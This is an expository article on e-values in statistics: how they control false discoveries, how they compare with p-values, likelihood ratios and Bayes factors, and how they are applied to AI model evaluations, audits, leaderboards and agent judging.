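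The e-value procedure keeps the expected value of FDP/α̂ at most 1 even when the level α̂ is chosen after seeing the data. *Choosing the nominal level post-hoc with knockoffs using e-values* (2025) explains that a researcher who picks a small level will on average be able to choose only sets with few false discoveries. The ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does not guarantee this. If all null hypotheses are true and the p-values are independent, the smallest level at which it rejects anything is uniform between 0 and 1. Always picking that level therefore fails in the same way as rejecting at level p with a single ordinary p-value.

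*Tuning the false discovery rate in the closed eBH procedure* (2026) points out that, even when this bound holds, the false discovery proportion averaged over many studies can be higher than the average of the levels that researchers report. The average false discovery proportion over many studies is easier to interpret if they all use the same level. For 1,000 studies at α = 0.05, a formula in that paper gives a probability of at most 2.9% that this average reaches 7%.

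### Many analyses of one data set

A *multiverse analysis* tests every defensible combination of treatment, outcome and subgroup in a data set instead of reporting only one. The tests share data, so their dependence is unknown, but e-BH and the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure are both valid under any dependence. *The role of e-values in multiverse analysis* compares the two procedures in simulations and on a survey of teenagers.

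The study found that two simple calibrators, the mixture calibrator and Shafer's, had more power than the universal and soft-rank e-values. It simulated 1,000 data sets for each of several sample sizes between 100 and 10,000, with ten correlated explanatory variables whose effects ranged from 0 to 1. Its universal e-value averaged over a prior distribution instead of splitting the data. In logistic regressions tested at the 5% level, the calibrators rejected a true null hypothesis in 0.1% to 0.6% of simulations, and the other two e-values never did.

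The calibrators' advantage was clearest in small samples. In large samples, the soft-rank e-value nearly matched the mixture calibrator in some settings, but it took over three minutes to compute for a logistic regression with 10,000 observations, compared with about a quarter of a second for the calibrators.

The study then simulated whole multiverses with 5 treatments and either 5 or 20 outcomes. This gave 25 hypotheses, 12 of them false, or 100 hypotheses, 48 of them false. Each data set had 1,000 or 10,000 people, and the study simulated 1,000 data sets for each combination. Closed e-BH with calibrated p-values and the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure had similar power. Benjamini–Yekutieli had slightly more power with 25 hypotheses and 1,000 people, and slightly less with 100 hypotheses and 10,000 people.

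The paper attributes the change to the number of hypotheses, K, because the Benjamini–Yekutieli factor grows with K and e-BH has no such factor. Its own rule of thumb does not support this. Under that rule, e-BH with the mixture calibrator is more powerful if (ln p)² is less than ln K + 0.577, where p is the p-value at the edge of rejection. For 100 hypotheses, p would have to be above 0.10, which is far too large for either method to reject. At the 5% level, e-BH would be more powerful only with around 10²⁰ hypotheses. A more likely explanation is that closed e-BH adapts when many null hypotheses are false, although the paper reports that closed and plain e-BH gave almost identical results.

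The real data came from a British survey of 11,884 teenagers, with a little over 8,200 complete records for each outcome. The study tested 8 measures of mental well-being against 5 measures of technology use, for a total of 40 hypotheses. Without correction, 12 p-values were below 0.05 and 6 e-values were at least 20. Closed e-BH with the mixture calibrator rejected 4 hypotheses, and Benjamini–Yekutieli rejected the same 4 plus 3 more. The universal and soft-rank e-values led to no rejections.

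| Outcome | Technology | e-value | Benjamini–Yekutieli adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low self-esteem | Internet | 37,790 | 0.00002 |
| Depressive symptoms | Social media | 1,851 | 0.0003 |
| Problems with peers | Internet | 757 | 0.0006 |
| Depressive symptoms | Internet | 396 | 0.0009 |
| Low pro-sociality | Electronic games | 52.6 | 0.010 |
| Total difficulties | Electronic games | 36.9 | 0.013 |
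| Low self-esteem | Social media | 15.7 | 0.036 |

With 40 hypotheses, the e-BH threshold for a fifth rejection is 160, so an e-value of 52.6 is not nearly enough.

According to the study, e-values are mainly useful for combining evidence. To test whether a technology is related to any of the eight outcomes, the study averaged the eight e-values, which gave 4,869 for the internet, 236 for social media and 13.6 for electronic games. Bonferroni-corrected p-values supported a relationship for all three technologies at the 5% level, but the average e-value for games is below the corresponding threshold of 20. The average is simpler to report but again has less power.

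It also multiplied the British e-values by e-values from an independent American survey of 77,487 people. For television and depression, the British e-value was 0.798 and the American one 126,827, so the product is about 101,000. This is evidence of an association in at least one country, and all of it comes from the American survey. Each product is a valid e-value, but the paper warns that running e-BH on the first survey and again after adding the second does not control the false discovery rate across both runs.

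## Which number better measures evidence

The guarantees described so far concern decisions, either how often a test rejects wrongly or the average loss from wrong rejections. Many researchers also use the p-value itself to measure the strength of evidence, taking p = 0.001 as stronger evidence than p = 0.04. The American Statistical Association said in 2016 that a p-value by itself is not a good measure of evidence. Chugg and colleagues ask whether an e-value does better. The answer depends on what a measure of evidence should do, and three schools of statistics disagree about that.

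### What the three traditions ask

In the *error-probability* tradition, which goes back to Fisher, Neyman and Pearson, a measure of evidence must rarely show strong evidence against a true hypothesis, with a stated bound on how often this happens. It should also be able to assess a single hypothesis without specifying an alternative.

Members of the likelihood tradition, such as A. W. F. Edwards and Richard Royall, measure evidence by comparing how probable the data are under two hypotheses. If the data are seven times as probable under the first as under the second, they favour the first by a factor of seven. On this view, the researcher's beliefs and her reasons for stopping data collection don't affect the strength of the evidence.

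In the Bayesian tradition, evidence is whatever changes the odds between two hypotheses. The usual measure is the *Bayes factor*, the ratio of the probabilities of the data under the two hypotheses, each averaged over a prior. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the posterior odds.

These demands conflict, so no number can satisfy everyone. Likelihoodists deny that there can be evidence against a single hypothesis. Subjective Bayesians accept that analysts with different priors will report different evidence, which the other two schools reject. Chugg and colleagues therefore collect 21 criteria from all sides and check each measure against them.

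In the table, the likelihood ratio compares two simple hypotheses. A subjective Bayes factor uses the analyst's own prior, and an objective one takes its prior from a formal rule. Most problems have many e-values, so the last two columns separate the properties all of them share from those that at least one has.

| Criterion | Who asks for it | p-value | Likelihood ratio | Bayes factor, subjective | Bayes factor, objective | Every e-value | Some e-value |
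|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single number | all three | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Graded, with no fixed threshold | all three | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same for every analyst | error, likelihood | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Coherent across nested hypotheses | others | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Favours the truth as data grow | Bayes, likelihood | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
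| Same meaning at every sample size | Bayes, likelihood | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Unaffected by units of measurement | Bayes, likelihood | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Unaffected by rewriting the parameters | Bayes, likelihood | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Works for one hypothesis alone | error | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bounds long-run error rates | error | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
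| Handles composite hypotheses | others | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Handles hypotheses with no fixed family of distributions | others | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Depends on the data only through the likelihood | likelihood | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Never exceeds some likelihood ratio | likelihood | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Combines under unknown dependence | others | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
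| Combines over a fixed number of studies | all three | Yes | Yes | Yes* | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Combines when results decide whether to run another study | others | No | Yes | Yes* | No | Yes | Yes |
| Same total whether pooled or taken study by study | Bayes, others | No | Yes | Yes* | No | No | Yes |
| Ignores studies that might have followed other results | others | No | Yes | Yes* | No | Yes | Yes |
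| Ignores unrealised features of the experiment | Bayes, likelihood | No | Yes | Yes* | No | No | Partly |
| Allows stopping within a study | Bayes, likelihood | No | Yes | Yes* | No | No | Yes |

An asterisk means that the number keeps its interpretation but does not bound error rates.

P-values meet 8 of the criteria in full, every e-value meets 12, subjective Bayes factors meet 14 and the simple likelihood ratio meets 16. Chugg and colleagues warn against treating the list as a scorecard, because the criteria differ in importance, but they conclude that e-values, judged only by the properties they all share, satisfy more criteria than any other measure that handles composite hypotheses. Their table does not support this, since subjective Bayes factors also handle composite hypotheses and meet 14. E-processes meet two more criteria than e-values in general, because they allow stopping within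 a study and give the same total for pooled data, but this only ties them with subjective Bayes factors. Some of the table's verdicts are also debatable. For example, it lists p-values as not invariant to units, yet the p-value of the normal test is the same in metres as in feet.

### The same p-value at different sample sizes

Suppose several studies of different sizes test whether a normal mean is 0 against the alternative that it is half a standard deviation. Each has a standardised sum of X = 2, and so a one-sided p-value of 0.023. Under the alternative, X has mean λ = √n/2, where n is the sample size, so the likelihood ratio is exp(2λ − λ²/2).

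| Measurements | Sample mean | p-value | Power at the 5% level | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00σ | 0.023 | 26% | 4.5 |
| 16 | 0.50σ | 0.023 | 64% | 7.4 |
| 36 | 0.33σ | 0.023 | 91% | 4.5 |
| 64 | 0.25σ | 0.023 | 99% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0.20σ | 0.023 | over 99.9% | 0.08 |
| 144 | 0.17σ | 0.023 | over 99.9% | 0.002 |

With 16 measurements, the sample mean equals the mean under the alternative hypothesis. With 64, it lies halfway between the two hypotheses, so the data are equally probable under both. With 100, the data are 12 times as probable under the null hypothesis, although most researchers would still reject it because of the p-value. Statisticians call this conflict the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox.

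Lakens (2021), in *Why p-values should be interpreted as p-values*, makes the same point using statistical power. His example is a two-sided p-value of 0.168, which Muff and colleagues propose labelling "no evidence". In a normal test with 50% power, this result slightly favours the alternative, by about 1.1 to 1. With 99% power, it favours the null by about 53 to 1, and even p = 0.04 favours the null by about 3 to 1. Lakens adds that three studies with p = 0.168 can together reject the null at the 5% level, which would be odd if each had contributed no evidence.

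A large study with X = 2 does support an effect smaller than σ/2, as a defender of the p-value could point out. At every sample size, a result of X = 2 is exp(2), or about 7.4, times as likely under a mean of 2σ/√n as under a mean of 0. But for 10,000 measurements that mean is only 0.02σ, and the researcher finds it only after seeing the data.

### Why a payoff keeps its meaning

The likelihood ratios in the table are also e-values. A sceptic who bets one unit on a mean of σ/2 receives 7.4 units after 16 measurements and 0.08 after 100. If the null hypothesis is true, she expects no profit at either sample size, so multiplying the stake by 7.4 is equally impressive in a small study and a large one. Chugg and colleagues therefore treat a given e-value as meaning the same at every sample size.

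That verdict holds for the bet, but an e-value solves the sample-size problem for a particular alternative only if the researcher bets on that alternative. The all-or-nothing e-value, for example, pays 20 when p ≤ 0.05, so it pays 20 for every row of the table, including the study of 100 measurements in which the data favour a mean of 0 over σ/2 by 12 to 1. The sceptic did multiply her money by 20, but she had bet on a significant result, not on a mean of σ/2.

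### Other criteria that separate them

One criterion for a measure of evidence is that it favours the truth as data grow. An ordinary p-value fails this criterion because, under a true null hypothesis, it is uniform at any sample size, so it falls below 0.05 as often with ten million observations as with ten. The likelihood ratio for a mean of σ/2 against the null meets it. When the null is true, this ratio shrinks towards zero, with a typical value of exp(−n/8) after n measurements, or about 4 in a million after 100. Some e-values also fail the criterion, including the constant e-value of 1.

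**Coherence.** If the hypothesis "the mean is 0 or less" is false, then "the mean is 0" is also false, so the evidence against the broader claim should never exceed that against the narrower one. P-values can violate this. At X = 2, the one-sided p-value for a mean of 0 or less is 0.023, which is smaller than the usual two-sided p-value of 0.046 for a mean of exactly 0.

E-values can violate it in the same way. Suppose a sceptic tests a mean of exactly 0 by putting half the stake on λ = 2 and half on λ = −2. At X = 2 she receives 3.7. To test a mean of 0 or less, she would put the whole stake on λ = 2 and receive 7.4. She could have avoided the conflict by using the second bet for both tests, because any e-value for the broader hypothesis is also valid for the narrower one, but then she could not have detected a negative mean.

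A p-value depends on outcomes that did not occur, so the same data can give different p-values under different stopping plans. Suppose a researcher tosses a coin and gets tails, heads, tails, heads, heads. If she had planned five tosses, the one-sided p-value for bias towards heads is 0.50. If she had planned to stop at two heads in a row, and counts an early stop as evidence of that bias, it is 0.59. The likelihood ratio of a 70% coin to a fair one is 0.99 under both plans.

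John Pratt's voltmeter example from the 1960s illustrates the difficulty. An engineer measures a set of voltages, all below 10, and a statistician calculates a p-value for their mean. He then learns that the meter cannot read above 10, which invalidates his calculation because any higher voltage would have appeared as 10. The engineer tells him she had a better meter ready for voltages above 10, so the original p-value is valid. The next day she finds that the better meter was broken, and he has to redo the calculation, even though none of the readings has changed.

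This does not affect the likelihood ratio of two simple hypotheses. Whether it affects e-processes in general is not known, because mathematicians define them for random variables whose definitions are settled, and the statistician did not know exactly what he was observing. According to Grünwald, solving the problem requires a formula that can contain both variables with known definitions and variables with unknown ones, and may need tools from epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge.

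### When a Bayes factor is an e-value

Grünwald stresses in *E is the new P* that if the null hypothesis is simple, every Bayes factor against it is an e-value, whatever prior the analyst puts on the alternative. Averaging the alternative over a prior produces a single distribution for the data, so the Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio.

For example, an analyst who has no particular effect in mind may give the mean a normal prior with centre 0 and standard deviation σ. With X = 2, the Bayes factor falls from 2.2 for 4 measurements to 0.72 for 100 and 0.07 for 10,000. The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox therefore arises even though she did not choose a particular alternative in advance. Each Bayes factor is also a valid e-value.

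With a composite null hypothesis, the Bayes factor averages 1 only if one also averages over the prior on the null. An e-value must average at most 1 under every distribution in the null. Suppose the null is that a coin lands heads either 40% or 50% of the time, with prior probability one half each, and the alternative is 70%. If 15 of 20 tosses land heads, the Bayes factor is 22.2. Its average over all outcomes of 20 tosses is 0.28 for the 40% coin and 1.72 for the fair coin, so it is not an e-value.

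If the analyst instead puts all the null's prior weight on the fair coin, the Bayes factor is the likelihood ratio, which is 12.1 for 15 heads. Its expected value is 1 for the fair coin and less than 1 for the 40% coin, so it is an e-value for the whole null. Grünwald, De Heide and Koolen show that for many null hypotheses, the growth-rate optimal e-value is a Bayes factor with a special prior on the null, which depends on the prior chosen for the alternative.

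The best-known case is the t-test, which checks whether a normal mean is 0 when the standard deviation σ is unknown. The usual Bayes factor puts a prior on the effect measured in standard deviations, and a prior proportional to 1/σ on σ. This Bayes factor is an e-value, and even an e-process, because the prior on σ makes it depend only on ratios between the measurements. Under the null hypothesis those ratios have the same distribution for every σ, so the composite null can be treated as a simple one.

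Grünwald and his co-authors suggest that followers of Fisher, of Neyman and of the Bayesian Harold Jeffreys may all accept e-values. But Bayesians have a reason to hesitate, because the analyst who believes that 40% and 50% are equally likely must give up that belief to obtain an e-value, even though her Bayes factor of 22.2 is the correct multiplier for her odds.

### The case against e-values

The first limitation Chugg and colleagues discuss is that one null hypothesis admits many e-values. The reported evidence therefore depends on how the analyst chose to bet. In the normal example with X = 2, two careful analysts could report e-values of 7.4 and 0.08.

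They reply that analysts also choose among p-values, and that a Bayes factor depends on the prior. But they concede that the choice is clearer for p-values. Error statisticians agree that a good p-value gives high power, and in simple problems, such as the one-sided normal test, a single p-value is best for every alternative. The e-value for that test depends on a choice of λ. There is less agreement that e-values should be log-optimal, and with a composite alternative, the various generalisations of log-optimality lead to quite different bets.

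Because e-values are not unique, an analyst can also *e-hack* by calculating several and reporting the largest. Suppose she tries λ = 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5 on the same X. The largest of the five e-values has an expected value of 2.65 when the mean is 0, so it is not an e-value. She can instead report their average, which is an e-value. At X = 3 the largest is 90 and the average is 34.6, which is less than half as large but still enough to reject at the 5% level.

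The guarantee holds only if the analyst chooses the bet λ before seeing the data it concerns, as Grünwald states in proving his risk bound. With e-values she therefore doesn't need to register a significance level or a stopping rule, but she must still register the bet. A reader who cannot check when she chose λ has as much reason to be suspicious of an e-value as of a p-value.

A small e-value does not necessarily support the null hypothesis, because the sceptic may have bet badly. For it to count as support, Chugg and colleagues require that its reciprocal be a valid e-value against the alternative, and that someone could take the alternative seriously as a description of the world.

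Their example of the second condition comes from file compression. If the program zip shortens a file of supposedly random bits by k bits, then 2ᵏ is an e-value against the claim that the bits are fair coin tosses. A saving of 20 bits gives an e-value of about a million, which is excellent evidence against that claim. The corresponding alternative is an intricate distribution implied by the way zip encodes files, and nobody believes it produced the bits. If the file instead grows by 20 bits, the e-value is about one in a million, and the only conclusion is that fair tosses explain the data better than that distribution does. The bits may still follow some pattern that zip cannot detect.

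The universal e-value avoids incoherence when the alternative stays the same. It divides the likelihood under a predicted alternative by the highest likelihood that the null allows. Enlarging the null cannot lower the denominator, so the evidence against it never grows. The log-optimal e-value is not coherent in general, but against a simple alternative it is at least as large as the universal e-value for every data set and sometimes larger. An analyst who insists on coherence therefore sometimes gives up evidence.

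The other limitation Chugg and colleagues discuss is that e-values will not satisfy committed likelihoodists. In 1962 Allan Birnbaum argued that evidence depends on the data only through the likelihood. He derived this from two modest principles: that a summary containing all the information about a parameter carries all the evidence about it, and that only the experiment actually performed counts. Birnbaum's conclusion rules out p-values, and many frequentists reject it while accepting both principles. Statisticians still dispute the proof. E-values fall between p-values and the likelihood view. For any distribution in the null hypothesis, some likelihood ratio is at least as large as the e-value, but the analyst may bet in ways that violate Birnbaum's conclusion.

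### What defenders of p-values reply

Lakens agrees that p-values do not measure evidence but still recommends them for making decisions with a known maximum error rate. He notes that when the null hypothesis is true, p = 0.001 is as likely as p = 0.999, so a small p-value cannot be strong evidence merely because it is rare. In his view, researchers who reject the null hypothesis act as if there is an effect until new data prove them wrong.

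This use can give more than a yes-or-no answer. Neyman and Pearson allowed for a region of doubt, in which the researcher rejects neither hypothesis and collects more data. She can also test whether the effect is smaller than any that would matter, which lets her reject meaningful effects as well as an effect of zero.

On this view, criticism of the p-value as a measure of evidence is irrelevant, though Neyman himself sometimes used the language of evidence. In 1976 he wrote that he preferred "no evidence against H is found" to "do not reject H".

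Lakens (2024), in *How were we supposed to move beyond p < .05*, argues that proposed replacements for p-values usually lead back to the same kind of yes-or-no claim. Users of Bayes factors often treat values below 3 as too weak for a claim, Royall suggested a threshold of 8 for likelihood ratios, and e-values have a threshold of 20. Lakens also told journal editors who wanted to replace p-values with estimates that estimates are not evidence either, and that no statistical method can supply the probability that a hypothesis is true (quoted in *d lakens responds to confidence interval crusading journal editors*, 2022).

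The practical problems also have older remedies. A researcher can register her significance level, sample size and analysis before collecting data, and group sequential designs let her stop early with more power than e-processes had in the clinical simulations reported above. According to Grünwald, ordinary p-values suffice for decisions when the loss from a false rejection has only one possible value, which does not depend on the data. A trial with one registered decision meets both conditions. Ramdas and Wang themselves call e-values "one tool (though certainly not the only one)" for improving reproducibility. The older remedies work less well when something unplanned happens, such as a funder deciding to extend a trial after seeing its results.

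Error rates and evidence are also different quantities, so a researcher may want both. According to *A reckless guide to P-values* (2019), evidence concerns a particular data set and its hypotheses, while the error rate belongs to the procedure, and inferences should take account of both. Lakens likewise suggests reporting a Bayes factor beside every p-value. If the null hypothesis is simple, that Bayes factor is an e-value, so a paper could report a p-value for the planned decision and an e-value for readers who want to combine the study with others.

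### E-values as a stricter kind of p-value

Koning and Clerico question whether e-values and p-values are competing measures of evidence. The reciprocal of an e-value is a p-value that stays valid when the significance level depends on the data. Koning therefore describes e-values as p-values with a stronger error guarantee, "thinly veiled" by the reciprocal. Clerico concludes from the same correspondence that e-value theory specialises p-value theory rather than discarding it, though he thinks "e-values are just p-values" would be an unappealing slogan.

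If they are right, the 21 criteria do not count against p-values in general. The reciprocal of an e-value is a p-value, and taking the reciprocal loses no information, so a column for "some p-value" would have the same entries as the column for "some e-value". The criticisms apply to the usual p-value, which is uniform under the null hypothesis, so that a test at any fixed level α rejects a true null with probability exactly α. In the study of 100 measurements with X = 2, the usual p-value is 0.023 and the reciprocal of the e-value from a bet on a mean of σ/2 is 12, and both are valid p-values for the same null hypothesis.

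At a significance level fixed in advance, researchers reject the null hypothesis more often with the usual p-value than with an e-value, and they don't need to specify an alternative. An e-value reflects how well the data fit the effect the researcher predicted, and she can multiply it by the e-values from later studies. Koning's theorem gives researchers who already trust p-values a way to adopt e-values without changing their statistical philosophy, but it does not show that "evidence" means a guarantee on expected size distortion. A likelihoodist would say that neither number measures evidence without a stated rival hypothesis.

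## Use in evaluations of AI systems

People who evaluate AI systems routinely do things that invalidate an ordinary p-value. In a typical evaluation, a language model answers a set of prompts, and a person or program grades each answer as pass or fail. Each answer takes computing time and often an expert's time, so evaluators stop when the result looks clear. They choose new prompts in response to earlier answers, and they compare dozens of models on several *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of test questions. They often decide how much error to tolerate only after they know whether the result would delay a release.

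The samples can also be small. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that practitioners often curate only 10 to 50 test cases, too few for the large-sample approximations behind many standard tests.

### Testing a failure rate

Suppose the null hypothesis is that a model fails on at most 1% of runs, where a run is one attempt at a randomly drawn prompt. The evaluator bets on a failure rate of 3%. Each failure multiplies her evidence by 0.03/0.01 = 3, and each pass multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. The product is an e-process, so by Ville's inequality she may check it after every run and reject at the 5% level the first time it reaches 20.

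| Runs | Failures | e-value | p-value if she had planned exactly this many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 3.7 | 0.079 |
| 200 | 6 | 13.9 | 0.016 |
| 300 | 9 | 51.9 | 0.0036 |

After 200 runs, p is 0.016, so an evaluator who had committed to exactly 200 runs could reject at the 5% level. An evaluator using the e-value cannot reject yet, because 13.9 is too small, but she can continue the evaluation. After 300 runs she can reject at 5%, or claim any level down to 1.9%, even if she picks it after seeing the result. A claim at the 1% level needs an e-value of 100, so she would have to do more runs. She cannot use the p-value of 0.0036, because she extended the evaluation after seeing the first 200 results. Rejection shows that the failure rate is above 1%, but does not show that it is 3%.

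If she instead recomputed the p-value after every run, a single failure in the first five runs would give p = 0.049. For a model that fails exactly 1% of the time, she would then have about a 14% chance of a false rejection within 200 runs.

With a fixed budget of 300 runs, the ordinary test has more power than the e-process. It rejects at seven or more failures, which a model with a 3% failure rate produces 80% of the time. The e-process rejects 71% of the time within the same budget but uses only about 190 runs on average. An evaluator who looks at the e-value only once, at the end, needs nine failures to reject and has 55% power.

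A small e-value does not show that the model is safe. To claim a failure rate below 1%, an evaluator has to test the reverse null hypothesis, that the rate is at least 1%, and bet that failures are rarer. If the evaluator bets on no failures at all, 299 passes in a row bring the e-value to just above 20, but a single failure reduces it to 0.

All of this requires that, under the null hypothesis, each run fails with probability at most 1% given every earlier result. If the evaluation software stores answers and enters each result twice, three failures in 100 real runs are counted as six in 200, and the e-value comes out as 13.9 instead of 3.7. At a true failure rate of 1%, the product computed from the duplicated results averages about 52 after 100 real runs, whereas a valid e-value averages at most 1.

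The way an evaluator picks prompts can also invalidate the test. Suppose a model always fails one prompt in a benchmark of 100 and always passes the other 99. Its average failure rate is 1%, so the null hypothesis is true, but an evaluator who finds the failing prompt and runs it three times gets an e-value of 27. She can avoid this by testing a null hypothesis that covers every prompt or group she might pick, or by keeping the average as her target and correcting for how she picks prompts.

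### Searching for weak spots

Zhou and colleagues change the null hypothesis to the claim that the system reaches a target score on every subgroup that makes up at least 5% of its inputs. An auditor may then pick any such subgroup for any reason, draw a case from it at random and multiply her evidence by a likelihood ratio. If the null hypothesis is true, no choice of subgroup makes her evidence grow on average. If the target accuracy is 85% and the alternative hypothesis is an accuracy of 60%, a wrong answer multiplies the evidence by 2.7 and a right one by 0.71.

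One study tested auditing with e-processes on 448 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark, using simulated right and wrong answers with lowered accuracy in chemistry. The target was 85%, each audit could use up to 250 cases, and each setting was run 100 times. An auditor who already knew the weak subgroup could detect the weakness in as few as 15 to 25 cases. An automatic auditor that had to find the subgroup took longer, but it detected the weakness substantially more often than fixed sampling plans. The most powerful e-process learned which failure rate to bet on and divided its stake among several possible starting points, so that an unsuccessful early search did not use it all up.

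The second test used a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators on 88% of 2,268 items, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. With a target of 83%, the same e-process again had higher power than every alternative except an auditor who knew the weak categories in advance.

The fixed sampling plans in these experiments also used e-processes, so the gain comes from choosing cases adaptively. The experiments do not compare e-values with an ordinary fixed-sample test.

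An auditor who finds nothing may have searched badly. Zhou and colleagues therefore test a second null hypothesis, that from a chosen point onward the auditor's strategy always samples subgroups below the target. Rejecting it means the system passed this particular audit. They prove that before the chosen point, no valid test of this hypothesis can have power above its error rate. Even after that point, a pass supports a claim about the whole system only if the strategy would eventually find any weak subgroup that exists. In the simulations, fixed plans often passed systems that had a serious weakness in chemistry.

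### Favouring informative prompts

If the null hypothesis concerns an average, the evaluator can still draw some prompts more often than others, as long as she corrects for the unequal sampling. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) does this for human judgments of which of two models gave the better answer. The method runs two e-processes for each pair of models, one against the null hypothesis that the second model wins at most half the time and one against the null hypothesis that it wins at least half the time.

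With a bet on a 60% win rate, each win multiplies the evidence by 1.2 and each loss by 0.8, as for the coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The method then multiplies this factor by p/q, where p is the prompt's share in the target mix of prompts and q is the probability with which the evaluator drew it. If the evaluator draws a prompt 10% more often than its share, a win on it multiplies the evidence by 1.09 instead of 1.2. The average of the corrected factor over the evaluator's draws equals the average of the uncorrected factor over the target mix, which is at most 1 under the null hypothesis.

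A language model predicts which prompts will reveal a difference between the two systems being compared. Wrong predictions slow the test but do not invalidate it. The method, combined with a sorting algorithm that decides which models to compare next, ranked models using about 7% to 22% of the total evaluation budget.

Choosing questions cleverly does not always help. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, estimate one model's average accuracy on a fixed set of questions. They treat each candidate accuracy as a null hypothesis and build an interval from the e-values as described earlier. The evaluator uses records of earlier models' answers to predict how the new model will do on each question, and chooses questions based on these predictions.

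The experiments compare two kinds of e-value on simulated data. One is a likelihood ratio against the closest distribution in the null hypothesis, and the other bets directly on a corrected estimate of the accuracy. No rule for selecting questions was always best, and drawing them uniformly at random sometimes beat the adaptive rules. The betting method has to correct heavily for questions it rarely draws, which forces every bet to be small. The likelihood ratio loses more efficiency than the betting method when the new model differs from the old ones and the predictions are poor. Because the experiments have no fixed-sample baseline, they show which sequential method is more efficient but not how much efficiency is lost by allowing early stopping.

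*CELEUS* (2026) describes a similar method for stopping once an estimate is precise enough. An ordinary 95% confidence interval can lose its coverage if the evaluator keeps recalculating it and stops when it looks narrow. An earlier method, Cer-Eval, has a related problem because it uses the same answers to group the questions and to calculate the interval. CELEUS predicts a score for each question not yet graded, then corrects the total using the graded ones. The corrected total is right on average even if the predictions are poor, so the evaluator can bet against each candidate value. In experiments, CELEUS reached the target precision with 54% to 62% fewer graded questions than the baselines. When the system under test was larger, predictions from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters improved efficiency by 10% to 23% over the same method without predictions.

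### Leaderboards

A leaderboard ranks models by their average scores on a benchmark, often from a single run of each model. Scores vary between runs because models choose their words partly at random. In *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran ten small open models 20 times on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In 9 of the 20 runs, the ranking differed from the one based on all 20.

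To compare models, an evaluator can test, for each ordered pair, the null hypothesis that the first model's average score exceeds the second's by no more than a chosen margin. She divides the benchmark into blocks whose results are independent, such as separate conversations, and bets against the null hypothesis on each block. Two models can have equal averages even if each does better on some blocks, so betting more on the blocks that favour the first model could produce a gain when the null hypothesis is true. Making each stake proportional to the block's share of the benchmark prevents this. A version of Holm's method for e-values then keeps the probability of ever reporting a false advantage, across all pairs and all runs, at or below 5%.

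On GSM8K, the method settled 41 of the 45 pairs after two runs, while the fastest competing method with the same guarantee needed six. That competitor also uses e-processes, with a cruder allowance for variance, so the two-thirds reduction in runs is not a reduction relative to an ordinary test. In simulations where results were checked after every run, the ordinary tests, Holm-corrected t-tests, produced false advantages more often than the 5% target.

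The benefit depends on the blocks being independent. Gao and colleagues warn that different random seeds do not make results independent if the runs share a cache, the state of a provider's servers or a source of randomness in the grader. An evaluator cannot detect such a link from the finished table of scores. An evaluator who cannot rule it out within a run should treat the whole run as one block, which still requires the runs to be independent of one another. Using one block per run greatly reduces power. On ACEBench, a test of tool use, the method identified the top four models after four runs with separate blocks, but had not done so after 20 runs with one block per run.

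### Judging agents

An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, such as searching, calculating and running code. Users may want to stop a run that is going wrong to save computing time. A *verifier*, often another model, scores each step, but a low score does not come with a known probability of error.

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, test the null hypothesis that a run will end in a correct answer, so a false rejection stops a successful run. Their statistic is the likelihood of the run's scores so far among failed runs, divided by their likelihood among successful runs. They estimate this ratio from past runs with a simple classifier. The estimated ratio may not be a valid e-process, so the threshold 1/α does not guarantee an error rate of at most α. They therefore record the highest value the ratio reaches in each of a separate set of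 successful runs, and set the threshold so that few successful runs would cross it.

They compared four threshold rules, among others, on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. The limit on false alarms was 40%.

| Rule | Good runs stopped | Bad runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier score below a fixed cutoff | 60% | 84% |
| Likelihood ratio, randomised 1/α threshold | 41% | 84% |
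| Verifier score, threshold from past runs | 12% | 36% |
| Likelihood ratio, threshold from past runs | 31% | 78% |

Of the rules that kept within the limit on stopping good runs, the last rule caught the most bad runs. Some rules caught more but exceeded that limit. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the last rule used 84% of the computing tokens and cut accuracy from 57% to 49%. None of the baselines is a test at a planned step.

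A limit of 40% is loose, and stricter limits need more past data. With the split of the error allowance that Sadhuka and colleagues use, setting a threshold requires at least 116 successful runs for a 5% limit and at least 765 for a 1% limit. The guarantee also assumes that new runs resemble the old ones.

Some decisions have no known correct answer to check them against. If an agent changes a website to increase visits, evaluators have only noisy measurements of the change's true effect. Cho, Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth*, therefore calculate two e-values for each decision, one against the hypothesis that it was correct and one against the hypothesis that it was not. They use these e-values to derive bounds on the agent's quality, such as the share of its decisions that were correct. An evaluator may wait until the agent has finished to choose how to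 weight the decisions.

The researchers asked two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, to propose up to 50 changes each that would make the Python package NetworkX faster. They measured running times for each change until either e-value reached 100 or there were 150 pairs of measurements. When a correct change was defined as one that saves at least 5% of the running time, the estimated lower bound for Opus was about 0.15 and the estimated upper bound for Haiku was 0.11. These bounds are right on average over possible runs, but each model had only one run, and the paper presents the experiment as a case study.

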